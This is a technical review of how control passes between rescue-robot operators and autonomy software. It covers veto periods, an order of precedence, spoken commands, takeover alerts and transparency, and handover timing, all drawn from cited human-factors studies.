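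With a veto period, the software announces a takeover and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. Under a consent rule, the software takes over only if the operator agrees, so no response counts as a refusal. Consent protects an operator who is concentrating on a victim, but it is useless if the operator has collapsed. A veto period lets the software take over after a collapse, but the robot may also drive away from a victim because the operator was too absorbed to answer.

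Whether there is time for a veto depends on the hazard. Let *T* be the time until the robot reaches it, *b* the time the robot needs to stop, and *r* the time the operator needs to notice the announcement, understand it and object. The veto period *v* must satisfy

*r* ≤ *v* ≤ *T* − *b*

If the robot is five seconds from an edge and needs one second to stop, and the operator needs three seconds to respond, the veto period can last three to four seconds. If the robot is only three seconds from the edge, the veto period can last at most two seconds, which is too short for the operator to respond. The robot then has to stop first and let the operator decide what to do next.

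Neither Chiou and colleagues nor Panagopoulos and colleagues tested a veto period. Announcing each takeover would also take some of the operator's attention, so a fire service should announce only important takeovers and check in training how often operators respond in time.

### Negotiation

Chiou and colleagues proposed that the robot and operator negotiate control instead of simply overriding each other. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) applies negotiation theory to this transfer. Related work on choosing a path shows how such a negotiation can proceed.

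In *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024), the software scores possible movements and accepts some loss compared with its best option. The lowest score it will accept is

*U*(target) = *U*(max) − *U*(loss)

If the software's best path scores 10 and the loss it allows is 3, it will accept any path that scores at least 7. To set this loss, the software uses the force between person and machine to estimate how far the person is giving way, and adds up these estimates over several time steps. It allows a larger loss when the person gives way less.

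This prevents a struggle for control, but a stubborn operator usually prevails, right or wrong. Near a stairwell edge, the software would need a limit on how far it concedes. The method also relies on forces that a remote operator's ordinary joystick may not measure.

Time is another difficulty with negotiation. In *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann developed a negotiating planner for a robot that accompanies patients to examination rooms. They note that negotiation theory normally relies on deadlines to produce agreement, but many technical tasks have no natural deadline. A rescue robot often has one, such as the moment it would reach an edge, but that may come too soon for several rounds of offers. Negotiation therefore seems better suited to choosing a route or the next room than to an emergency takeover.

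### A fixed order of precedence

A fixed order of precedence settles in advance whose decision prevails. This can prevent a wrong judgment by the software from starting a series of reversals, though it doesn't improve the software's judgment. The operator also knows beforehand which changes they can refuse.

The experiments on conflict have not tested this remedy. In their trial of the predictive switcher, Ramesh and colleagues told participants that each participant and the software had equal authority, with neither ultimately in charge. That instruction suits a study of conflict, but a fire service could hardly use it, because the operator would be responsible for the robot without having the final say. The experimenter also counted a conflict only when an operator reversed the software's change within two seconds. Slower disagreements, such as when an operator waits to see what the robot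 will do before taking over, could go uncounted unless the participant reported them.

Jiang and Odom describe two opposing views on final authority. In his work on aviation, Billings held that the human operator must have it and that only the operator should decide when automation changes. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh argued that automation must have final authority when time is critical.

The inequality for the veto period suggests a way to apply both views. The operator's decision should prevail unless they have no time to respond, in which case the software can act first, but only to prevent the immediate harm. For example, the software can stop the robot at an edge to prevent a fall, but the decision to continue the search along another corridor can wait for the operator. The software's authority should therefore cover a particular action and end when that action is complete.

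The order of precedence also has to include people other than the operator. The incident commander may have closed a stairwell to the robot, and neither the operator nor the software should be able to reopen it. If a second operator has a controller, the order must specify whose commands prevail, because the two operators can conflict just as an operator and the software can.

### Authorisation levels and spoken orders

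*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes a way for software to reason about the conditions under which an operator intervenes. It draws on Pilot Authorization and Control of Tasks, an aviation approach in which the pilot authorises different degrees of automation for different tasks. A rescue team could also set the rules separately for each task. For example, it could let the robot take over driving unless the operator vetoes this within a set time, but require consent before the robot moves debris.

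Language models can turn ordinary speech into robot commands, but they introduce another possible disagreement, over what the operator meant. "I've got it" could be a claim to the controls or a reply to the commander on the radio. "Leave it there" could mean that the robot should stop or put down what it is carrying. If the model misinterprets the phrase, the operator and the software may both act on a handover that nobody ordered.

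A safer design would have the model translate speech into a short command in a fixed format, such as "robot drives to the landing, then operator drives", and read it back. The software would change control only after the operator confirmed the command. If the command was unclear, whoever had control would keep it. The model should have no place in the order of precedence, because its confidence in interpreting a command does not show that the speaker had the authority to give it.

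Unlike other commands, "stop" should work immediately for anyone, including a victim or a firefighter without a controller. A robot that stops because it misheard someone usually loses a few seconds, while one that waits for confirmation could hit a person. A physical stop button should also work without the language model, in case noise drowns out the voice or the model fails.

In the trials by Chiou and colleagues, operators changed autonomy levels with a button on a joypad, so the results don't cover errors with spoken control. A fire service considering spoken control should test it with radio traffic, masks and several people talking, and record every unintended change of control.

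### Whether the robot may refuse a human takeover

An operator who takes the joystick while a walking robot is halfway down a staircase could make it fall, so it may seem sensible for the robot to keep control until it reaches the landing. Chiou and colleagues suggest that an operator might similarly refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and that the software might require a handover in a critical situation.

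A robot may have some justification for briefly refusing to hand over control. An operator who has just looked up from a radio call may not know which leg is carrying the robot's weight, and waiting two seconds for the next stable step may do little harm. But the operator may have seen a person on the stairs whom the robot's sensors missed. The software may also be wrong about the manoeuvre, for example if it registers progress while the robot's legs are slipping.

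Stopping needs a different rule from steering. The robot should never refuse or delay a stop command. Refusing one would be hard to reconcile with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires a remote stop. The robot must stop in the safest way available, since cutting the power to a walking robot on a staircase could make it fall.

The robot could delay a transfer of steering, but only during manoeuvres that the fire service has listed and tested. The delay should last only until the robot reaches the next stable position. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s needs three seconds to cover the last 1.2 metres to a stair landing. With ten metres to go, it would need 25 seconds, so it should pause on a stable step instead. The operator should be able to end the delay by pressing the takeover button again. Requiring a second press protects against accidental presses while leaving the final decision with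 the operator.

A robot can block a single dangerous command without refusing a takeover. In some forms of teleoperation, the operator drives while the software prevents collisions, and the level of autonomy doesn't change. This can protect the robot from a slip of the thumb, but dust may look like a wall on the scanner. The operator should be able to switch off collision prevention when the camera shows a clear path, but should not be able to override a limit set by the incident commander.

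### A sample order of precedence

The table applies these rules to one ground robot with one operator. If several rows apply, the one nearest the top prevails. The times are examples, and a fire service would have to set its own from trials with its operators and robot.

| Rank | Situation | Whose decision prevails | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone presses a stop button or calls "stop" | The person who wants the robot to stop | Only the operator can restart it, after checking why it stopped. |
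| 2 | The incident commander has closed an area or recalled the robot | The incident commander | The operator can ask the commander to change the order. |
| 3 | A morally sensitive decision comes up | The person whom the fire service has assigned to make it | The robot holds still and reports what its sensors show. |
| 4 | The robot will reach a hazard before the operator can respond | The software, but only to stop or back away | The operator can take control as soon as the robot is still. |
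| 5 | The operator asks for control during a listed manoeuvre | The software, for up to three seconds | The operator can press again to take control immediately. |
| 6 | The operator asks for control at any other time | The operator, immediately | The software can warn of a hazard but cannot delay the transfer. |
| 7 | The operator has just reversed a takeover | The operator | The software can try again only with new evidence or after an unanswered prompt. |
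| 8 | The operator seems busy or absent, and no hazard is close | The operator, for a five-second veto period, then the software if the robot is fit to drive | The operator can object during the veto period or take control back later. |
| 9 | A spoken order is unclear | Whoever already has control | The software reads back its interpretation and waits for confirmation. |

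## Telling people that the robot has taken over, and why

Operators can object to a takeover only if they know about it. They need to know who is in control, what the robot will do next, why the software took over and with what confidence, and how to stop the robot.

Before a takeover, the operator has to decide whether to refuse it, so they most need to know what the robot plans to do and how long they have to object. During the switch, they need to know immediately who is steering. Information about the robot's reasons and uncertainty is most useful afterwards, when the operator is deciding whether to leave it in control. The way to stop the robot should be the same throughout, so that the operator never has to read instructions to find it.

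### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when the operator misjudges who is in control. An operator who wrongly believes that the robot is driving may turn to a floor plan while the robot stands in a doorway, waiting for a command. An operator who hasn't noticed that the robot has taken over may push the joystick, see no effect and conclude that the radio link has failed. If moving the joystick returns control to the operator, the push may instead interrupt a manoeuvre that the operator didn't know the robot had started.

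Mode confusion is an old problem in aviation. In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg after descending much too fast. Investigators thought the pilots might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same dial set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "3.3" in one mode and "33" in the other. Airbus later made the two modes easier to tell apart.

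The operator's screen should show the current mode for as long as it lasts, for example with a coloured border and the words "robot driving". An alert marks only the moment of change, so if there is only an alert, an operator who misses it has no other sign that the robot has taken over.

A label is not enough when the operator and the software steer together. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, describe a robot arm whose software guesses which object the operator wants and blends its own movement with theirs:

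*u* = (1 − α) × *u*(operator) + α × *u*(robot)

The software's share, α, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with its confidence in the guess. If α is 0.5 and the operator steers left as fast as the software steers right, the arm does not move sideways, although neither command was to stop. To understand why, the operator has to see which object the software has chosen.

### Three levels of transparency

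In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sorts what a robot should disclose into three levels, one for each part of situation awareness. If a robot takes over halfway down a ramp, it could disclose:

- **Level 1, current action and goal:** the robot is driving to the foot of the ramp.
- **Level 2, reasons:** the operator has turned away, and the robot is keeping right because rubble blocks the left side.
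- **Level 3, expected outcome and uncertainty:** the robot should arrive in 30 seconds, but the scanner cannot measure the last two metres well.

In the model, all of this counts as transparency. Verhagen separates disclosing information from clarifying it, so in his terms level 2 is mostly explanation. A designer can show the first level immediately and the others when the operator has time.

The reason given for a takeover should describe what the software measured. Chiou and colleagues chose fuzzy logic for their control switcher partly because it makes the switcher easier to understand. Since the switcher reacts to slow progress, "little progress towards the target" would be an accurate message. "You are having difficulty" would go beyond the measurement, and would be false if the operator had stopped to read a hazard sign. The accurate message would also help the operator see that the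 robot had mistakenly taken over because of a deliberate stop.

A report that the robot is "80 percent sure" is informative only if the robot is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports that number. Testers can check this against the robot's log.

### Sound, speech, screen and touch

When the switcher built by Chiou and colleagues takes over, an alarm sounds, a voice announces the new mode and a notice appears on the screen. The alarm alerts an operator who is looking away, and the notice remains for anyone who missed the voice.

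This triple alert deals with mode confusion but leaves out the reason for the takeover. In the trial with a real robot, a stated reason might have taught the operators what kind of stop triggers a takeover, though the unwanted takeovers would still have been wrong. The trials did not compare different alerts, so this benefit is untested.

| Channel | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Reaches an operator who is looking away | Carries little meaning, and other alarms can mask it |
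| Speech | Can name the mode and the reason | Takes time, competes with the radio, and leaves no trace |
| Screen | Stays visible and can show places and routes | Does not reach someone looking elsewhere |
| Touch | Works in noise, for example through a vibrating controller | Reaches only someone holding the controller, and offers few distinct signals |

Radio traffic could seriously interfere with spoken takeover messages. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, describe joint exercises with firefighters in Dortmund in July 2011, part of the EU-funded NIFTi project. The ground robot's operator and the mission commander generated the most radio traffic. When a situation became complex and the team had no strict rules for communication, radio and face-to-face conversation became overloaded. The operator, who most needs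 to hear a takeover message, may therefore already be listening to someone else.

Belsare and colleagues compared speech with on-screen display in a study of 25 people, who used a game controller to move a robot arm. Participants put groceries on shelves in one task and sorted recycling from a cluttered table in the other. The software gave the same help in every version except plain teleoperation, but what participants saw or heard about its guess at the target differed. The brief screen version drew a box around the object the software had chosen, while the detailed one marked every candidate and showed the software's confidence in each. The brief speech version named the new target whenever the guess changed, and the detailed one read out every candidate with a confidence above 40 percent.

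All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time during which the software's guess matched the participant's real target. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so knowing the robot's current goal was enough to improve coordination. Participants' preferences differed much more:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting in clutter |
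|---|---|---|
| Screen, chosen object only | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all candidates with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Speech, chosen object only | 12% | 16% |
| Speech, likely candidates with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Teleoperation | 4% | 8% |

People liked the details in the simple scene but found them a burden in the cluttered one. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Another found the detailed speech so distracting that they could not concentrate. Spoken details are harder to skip than numbers on a screen.

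These results support using the screen when the operator is already watching the robot. A screen alone is not enough for a takeover alert, because the software often takes over when the operator has looked away. Some participants preferred brief speech because it let them keep their eyes on the work. A sensible default therefore seems to be a sound with a few spoken words, plus a notice that stays on the screen.

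The experiment did not include touch. Belsare and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhang, Tron and Khurshid in which touch feedback improved agreement between person and robot during teleoperation. Touch would be a useful additional way to signal a takeover in loud places, but it would work poorly alone because an operator who had put the controller down would not feel it.

### An urgent message and a routine one

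A 25-word spoken message takes ten seconds at about 150 words a minute, and a robot moving at 0.4 m/s covers four metres in that time. The spoken part therefore has to be short and begin with what the operator needs to know first.

| | Urgent: the robot is about to reach the edge of a stairwell | Routine: the operator has turned away while the robot is on a clear ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | No announcement. The alarm sounds as the robot starts to brake. | A soft tone, then a voice: "Robot will drive. Press to keep control." A five-second countdown follows. |
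| At the switch | Voice: "Robot stopping. Edge ahead." Screen: "Robot has control: stopping." | Voice: "Robot driving." Screen: "Robot driving to foot of ramp, 12 metres." |
| Afterwards | Voice: "Stopped. Take control when ready." Screen: "Scanner shows a drop half a metre ahead. Camera view unclear." | Screen: "Robot took over because you were facing away. Surface uncertain for last two metres." |

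The stop and takeover buttons stay in the same place in both cases, and the screen labels them the whole time.

The urgent message is four words long and takes less than two seconds to hear. Two of the words give the reason, because an operator who hears only "Robot stopping" may assume a fault and try to drive on. The robot can report how uncertain its software is after it has stopped, when the operator has to decide whether the edge is real.

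The routine announcement takes nearly three seconds. The countdown should begin when the voice stops, because if it began with the first word, an operator who listened to the end would have only about two seconds left to object. A fire service should test such wording on operators in the middle of a radio call, since that is when they will hear it.

### Operators who took control back in a tunnel

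In December 2011, the NIFTi team tested a self-navigating robot in a real tunnel at an Italian fire service training area. The researchers filled a 25-metre stretch with wrecked vehicles, barrels, pallets and smoke. Seven people took turns operating the robot, each with about 40 minutes to assess the accident. They could send it to a waypoint by touchscreen or speech, and the robot could report whether an action was possible and when it started.

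All the operators began with a high level of autonomy, and all took control back about five metres into the tunnel, where the path became harder and many more objects came into view. They then gave small commands, such as "go left", or drove by hand. The researchers had added autonomy because operators in an earlier exercise had spent about half their time navigating, so these operators gave up its main benefit just where the work became demanding.

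Kruijff and colleagues suspect that poor transparency made the autonomy less acceptable. The robot often failed to complete an action or broke it off, without adequately telling the operator why. But they also mention that the robot was slow and that its navigation sometimes failed, either of which would give the operator a good reason to take over. Misheard commands are an unlikely cause, because a person stood in for the speech recognition software. The trial didn't compare this robot with one that failed equally often but explained each failure, so it can't show how much the lack of explanation mattered.

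Explaining a failure helps the operator respond to it. If the robot reports that it stopped because a gap is too wide, the operator can drive it across and then let it continue. Without an explanation, the operator has to guess whether the robot is planning, stuck or broken, and may reasonably stop using the autonomy altogether.

Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, reports that operators rated their own mental workload as average, while other observations showed stress and frustration. He attributes this partly to technical failures and partly to things being unclear to the operators. A fire service that relied only on workload ratings could miss the problem. He wants the operator to be able to tell whether the robot is doing something, what it is doing and why, and whether it has registered the goal as achieved.

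### What reasons add to status reports

In an online experiment with 72 people, separate from his study of moral decisions, Verhagen tested whether adding reasons to status reports helps. Each participant worked with a robot to search a simulated site for eight injured people and animals and carry them to safety within ten minutes. In one run, the person and the robot each had their own victims to rescue. In the other, they shared the task, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

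Four groups of 18 participants worked with robots that communicated differently. Verhagen paused each run twice to ask them about the robot, for example which areas it had searched.

| Robot | What it sent | Correct answers, separate work | Correct answers, shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Only requests for help | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | Its actions, decisions and discoveries | 42% | 59% |
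| Explaining | The same, with a reason every time | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | Most reasons only once, and fewer messages in the last five minutes | 44% | 69% |

All three communicating robots produced significantly better answers than the silent one when the work was separate, but only the explaining robot did when it was shared. Participants trusted all the communicating robots more than the silent one, but giving reasons did not raise trust significantly more than status reports did. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or team performance.

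The questions covered facts that were in the messages and that a silent robot's partner often could not see, which favoured the robots that sent more messages. The answers show that people took in the messages, which is useful, but not that they understood the whole scene. The finding of no extra workload comes from a simple game with text messages, and may not hold for someone driving a robot through smoke while listening to a radio.

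People whose robot explained itself, whether always or adaptively, left it to rescue more of the victims they had found than people with the silent robot did. This reliance was reasonable, since the robot asked for help with the tasks it could not do. The experiment doesn't show whether people would rely as much on a robot that explained itself but made errors, which is the more worrying case.

Designers can also fit the explanation to the person. In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team*, Kap (2022) first had people rank types of explanation for important situations in a simulated search. In the main experiment, 46 people led a team with a robot that either used the styles chosen for a team leader or picked styles at random. The adapted explanations significantly increased trust, satisfaction and how well people felt they understood the robot. Kap could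 not show that they improved team performance or situation awareness.

Even the favourable results are hard to apply because the baseline chose explanation styles at random. A random choice will sometimes produce an explanation that suits nobody, and few manufacturers would build a robot that way. A comparison with one fixed, sensible style would show whether adapting is worth the effort. Choosing styles by popularity is also likely to raise satisfaction without making the explanations more useful.

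### Explaining the options before the robot moves

A robot can also explain itself before it acts, which gives the operator a chance to choose differently. Verhagen built TEAMS around this idea. The firefighters he consulted wanted more autonomous navigation but preferred to make the decisions themselves.

The operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on the robot's map. The software then uses 22 rules, based on discussions with the firefighters, to score each place within the robot's sensing range from 0 to 1. A place scores very high if it is near both a door and a victim and the robot can reach it quickly. The robot proposes the three best places. The screen also shows the three worst and a chart of what produced the scores, and the operator can hide some of this information.

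Verhagen had four people use both TEAMS and teleoperation, for up to 15 minutes each, with a blurred camera image to imitate smoke. The median number of crashes was 3 with teleoperation and 0.5 with TEAMS. However, participants also explored fewer rooms with TEAMS (37.5 percent, compared with 87.5 percent) and found fewer victims (33 percent, compared with 75 percent). All four felt that they had more control with TEAMS and that control was easier, although two said that its three proposals limited them. Two hardly used the chart.

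The 26 video viewers rated the operator's workload at 49.6 out of 100 for TEAMS and 38.6 for teleoperation. They rated usability at 47.0 for TEAMS and 64.6 for teleoperation. One fire expert, who had driven firefighting robots, watched the same videos and preferred the proposals to driving by camera in poor visibility. He also wanted the option of full manual control, and suggested having one operator navigate and another mark objects.

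Verhagen concludes that videos shown to laypeople are a poor way to judge this kind of teamwork. That is plausible, since the viewers never had to struggle with the joystick, but the favourable view comes from only five people. The low number of rooms explored also suggests that the viewers were right to suspect that marking, reading and choosing slow the search. TEAMS differed from teleoperation in both autonomy and explanations, so the comparison can't show what the explanations contributed. For a robot that must cover a building quickly, it may be better to explain only the recommended destination and show the alternatives on request.

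### Whether trust follows the robot's performance

Trust calibration means that people adjust their trust in the robot to match how reliable it is, so more trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

In a simulated rescue with 80 participants, Verhagen had a robot give three pieces of advice about approaching rain. The second was wrong, and the robot then explained its error and apologised. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each piece of advice. The share of correct advice was 100 percent after the first piece, 50 percent after the second and 67 percent after the third. The last column of the table gives the correlation between trust and this share, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

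| How person and robot worked | After correct advice | After wrong advice | After correct advice again | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each could do everything alone | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Each had different tasks | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Could work jointly | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Had to work jointly | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

In the two groups that worked jointly, trust was still significantly below its starting level at the end. Verhagen takes the higher correlations in these groups as a sign of more accurate calibration. The correlations show that trust changed with the robot's accuracy, but not that it was ever at the right level, because someone who always trusts a robot too much can still trust it less after an error. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they correctly followed or ignored the advice. Everyone received the same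 kind of messages, so the experiment can't show whether the apology helped.

The robot could help operators calibrate their trust in its takeovers by showing how often past ones were reversed, information that an apology doesn't give. If the screen shows that operators reversed four of the last five takeovers triggered by slow progress, the operator has a reason to distrust that trigger without distrusting the robot's warnings about edges.

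Disclosure can also lead operators to trust a robot more than its reliability justifies. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, had people work with software that planned drone searches for a lost person. In the first of two experiments, telling people more about the software raised their trust, but by smaller and smaller amounts until it levelled off. Wang suggests that people may treat any reasonable disclosure as a sign of good intentions. If so, a convincing explanation could make an unreliable robot seem dependable. Testers should include runs in which the robot gives a convincing reason for a wrong takeover, and record how often operators reverse the takeover.

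### How much detail suits which moment

In the same experiment, the most detailed display led to the most accurate decisions but also the slowest. Participants' ratings of transparency rose with detail up to a point, then fell. In Wang's second experiment, however, participants rated the most detailed display as the most transparent, so the point at which detail becomes too much is not fixed. The loss of speed is the more useful finding for takeovers, because it suggests putting detail where the operator has time to use it.

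In an urgent takeover, the operator needs to know only the mode and the hazard. Before a routine takeover, the operator also needs to know the planned action and have a way to refuse it. While the robot is driving itself, the screen should keep showing the mode, destination and route, with reasons available on request. Once the robot has stopped or the operator has turned back to the screen, there is time to explain why the robot took over and what its sensors could not establish. The full record, including the options the software rejected, should be saved for training and the review after the mission.

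Training can also shorten messages. An operator who has learned that "slow progress" means the robot fell well short of its expected speed does not need that explained during a fire. Verhagen's adaptive robot similarly dropped most reasons after giving them once. Its results in the table are close to those of the robot that always explained, although the experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good.

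Adapting messages to time pressure is safer than adapting them to trust. In Wang's second experiment, one display changed its level of detail according to the participant's current trust, and trust grew about as quickly and as high as with the most detailed display. Raising trust is a doubtful goal for a rescue robot because the robot may not deserve it, which is also why trust is a poor trigger for takeovers.

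Short messages can bias the operator towards one choice through what the designer leaves out, as explanations of moral decisions can. A message that gives the reason for a takeover but doesn't mention that the scanner is noisy makes the takeover look safer than it is. If there is room for only one more item after the reason, the best one to add is usually the strongest evidence against letting the robot continue.

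People other than the operator need less detail, but they still need to know when the robot has taken over. Firefighters near the robot cannot see the operator's screen, so a light on its body could show them when it is moving by itself. Kruijff proposes specifying, for each role in a team, including the robot's, who has to know when that role fails. A routine takeover on a ramp need not interrupt the incident commander, but a robot that stops in a stairwell crews are about to climb should alert both the operator and the commander.

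## Returning control to a person in time

An operator may know that the robot is driving itself and still be unready to take over. After watching it for ten minutes, the operator has made none of the steering decisions, and may have only seconds to decide how to steer when the robot gets stuck.

### Why supervisors take over badly

Operators pay less attention when a robot seems to be working well. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot that could plan its own task. If a person did nothing for ten seconds, the robot carried out the next action in its plan. People let this happen more and more often, then stepped in more near the end as time ran out. The experiment used only a robot with accurate plans, so ignoring it did little harm. With a less reliable robot, the same habit would leave the operator least attentive after a long run without problems.

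Operators under time pressure can intervene late. One operator in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* reported switching to teleoperation partly out of "panic" and partly because they knew that parts of the mission remained. Another noticed an open door late in the mission and spent about the last five minutes trying to get a robot through it.

The operator also has to rebuild situation awareness, which includes knowing where the robot is, why it stopped and what will happen if it moves. This takes time even for people who have been driving. Yanco and Drury found in 2004 that operators spent an average of 30 percent of a time-critical search solely on building this awareness. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025) proposes that the awareness an operator needs depends on the surroundings and on what the robot can do. An operator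 may need very little on easy ground with a capable robot, but suddenly needs much more when the robot fails.

Operators' driving skills also fade without practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people out of practice at the task they have to take over, usually when something unusual has gone wrong. An operator who lets the robot climb every staircase will drive only on the ones it failed to climb. Training should therefore include regular manual driving, with exercises that start from positions in which a robot gets stuck.

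### How long a takeover takes

Few studies have measured how quickly operators can take control of remote robots. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipes while an operator supervises from a distance. In 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds between stopping the robot and steering it with a force-feedback device. The same experienced person did every trial on a fast local network and expected to take over, so a surprised operator would probably need longer. One trial failed because the arm collided with itself. The operator had not noticed the danger, although the screen showed the arm's full posture.

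Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured decisions instead of steering. In their online experiment, 400 people without drone training watched videos of a simulated drone that ran into trouble. Each video ended with a ten-second request for help, after which participants had seven seconds to choose one of six responses, such as going down or landing. On average, they chose in about three seconds.

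Many of these quick answers were wrong. Participants chose correctly 49 percent of the time when the request was only a beep, 51 percent when the screen also highlighted the relevant readings, and 57 percent when a voice gave the reason as well. The spoken reason's advantage was statistically significant in the 13 scenarios left after the researchers dropped seven, mostly ones where people could notice the problem and still choose the wrong response. Gundappa and colleagues suggest that five seconds might be enough for the decision. But the response times show only that people could answer quickly, and a fire service needs to know how long they take to answer correctly.

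The errors also suggest that a robot's request for help should show which responses are still possible, as well as what went wrong. When the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle ahead, many participants chose to land immediately, even though an icon showed that landing there was impossible. The request had highlighted the damage but not that icon.

Most other figures come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driver takeovers, found that average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. These times probably underestimate how long the operator of a remote robot would need, because a driver is already in the vehicle and can see the road directly. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), an interface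 that communicated through touch cut drivers' mean takeover time from about 8.0 to 4.4 seconds.

A faster takeover isn't necessarily better. Gundappa and colleagues cite a driving study by Gold and colleagues in which people reacted faster with five seconds' notice to take over than with seven, but drove worse.

### The handover, step by step

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a handover from a self-driving vehicle to a remote operator. The vehicle notifies the operator while it brings itself to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is safe. A similar sequence would suit a rescue robot that needs help:

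1. The robot warns the operator as soon as its software expects a problem, with a tone and a spoken reason.
2. It slows down, or holds its position if the problem is close. If the position is unsafe, it backs away along the route it came by.
3. The screen replays the last few seconds, marks the problem on the map and shows which movements are still possible.
4. The operator accepts by pressing a button. Until then, the robot keeps holding, and a separate plan covers what it does if nobody answers.
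5. The software checks that the joystick is centred, then passes all steering to the operator at once.
6. The screen shows "operator driving". The operator says "I have control" and makes a small test movement.

An operator who wants to take control without being asked can skip the first four steps, because the order of precedence normally gives operators control immediately.

An early warning gives the operator time to stop other work. Gundappa and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which drivers braked faster when a sound played 20 seconds before the takeover request. In another, drivers were slower to take the wheel when an explanation accompanied the request. Both results support giving the reason before the operator has to act.

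A warning must also reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated ground vehicles and drones. Participants rated their own situation awareness higher with a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from than with screens alone, and the vest didn't raise their workload. Unlike a vibrating controller, a vest can still warn an operator who has put the controller down. Participants reported less awareness and more workload with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, than with the ground vehicle, where they could come from eight. Each run had only about ten seconds of uneventful travel before the hazard, so the experiment doesn't show how well the vest would alert someone who had been bored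 for half an hour.

The best length for the replay depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more. In *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006) studied operators who answered help requests from a team of construction robots. Operators understood the situation fastest after watching 5 to 10 seconds from one camera, and most accurately after watching 10 seconds from three cameras. A rescue robot could show all three views when it is waiting safely and a single view when it is under an unstable ceiling.

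The check on the joystick prevents a sudden movement when control transfers. As a similar safeguard, the bolting system's interface helps the operator line up the hand control with the robot's tool before connecting the two. Its software also brings the robot to a safe state before switching and lets only one party steer at a time.

The time budget below combines these measurements with some assumptions. It leans towards the longer times because the robot has to allow for slow handovers.

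| Step | Time allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and spoken reason | 5 s | Gundappa and colleagues' full-sentence requests took 4 to 6 s |
| Operator breaks off other work | 3 s | Assumption |
| Replay of the last events | 10 s | Longest single-camera replay among Sellner and colleagues' fastest |
| Decision and acceptance | 5 s | Time limit suggested by Gundappa and colleagues |
| Taking hold of the controls, transfer | 10 s | Slowest takeover in the bolting trials |
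| Confirmation by both sides | 2 s | Assumption |
| Total | 35 s | |

A robot moving at 0.4 m/s covers 14 metres in 35 seconds. At half that speed it covers 7 metres, which may still be further than it can see through smoke. A robot can therefore realistically keep driving during a handover only when it can predict the problem well ahead, such as reaching the end of the area it is allowed to search. If it finds a gap in the floor three metres ahead, it has to stop before handing over control.

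No experiment has tested this whole sequence, so a fire service should time each step in its own drills. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), which is about automated vehicles, measured how long operators took to accept a request separately from how long they took to complete the task. Timing the steps separately shows whether a slow handover needs a better alert or a better display.

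Handing control back to the robot carries a similar risk, because its software's information about the situation can also become unreliable. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examined drone software that keeps a running memory of its flight. The memory became less reliable while a person was in control, especially during long overrides, which could increase the risk of collision afterwards. Even helpful interventions sometimes caused a failure on a flight that would otherwise have succeeded. Resetting the memory did not consistently help, but information about the override let the software adjust how much it relied on its memory. Before handing back control, the operator should check that the robot's position, map and next goal are still correct.

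### When the robot should ask for help

A help request is an alert the robot sends to get a person to intervene. The person can take over the steering, or sometimes just place a waypoint on the far side of an obstacle and let the robot drive there itself. The robot loses time if it sends the request too late, but sending requests too often interrupts people unnecessarily.

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to decide when to return control to a person. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested one that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds, or had explored no new area for 10 seconds. Operators can easily learn this rule, but it doesn't measure whether the robot needs help. A robot driving at 0.4 m/s through more than four metres of corridor it has already mapped triggers an alert, even if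 it is on its way to an unexplored room.

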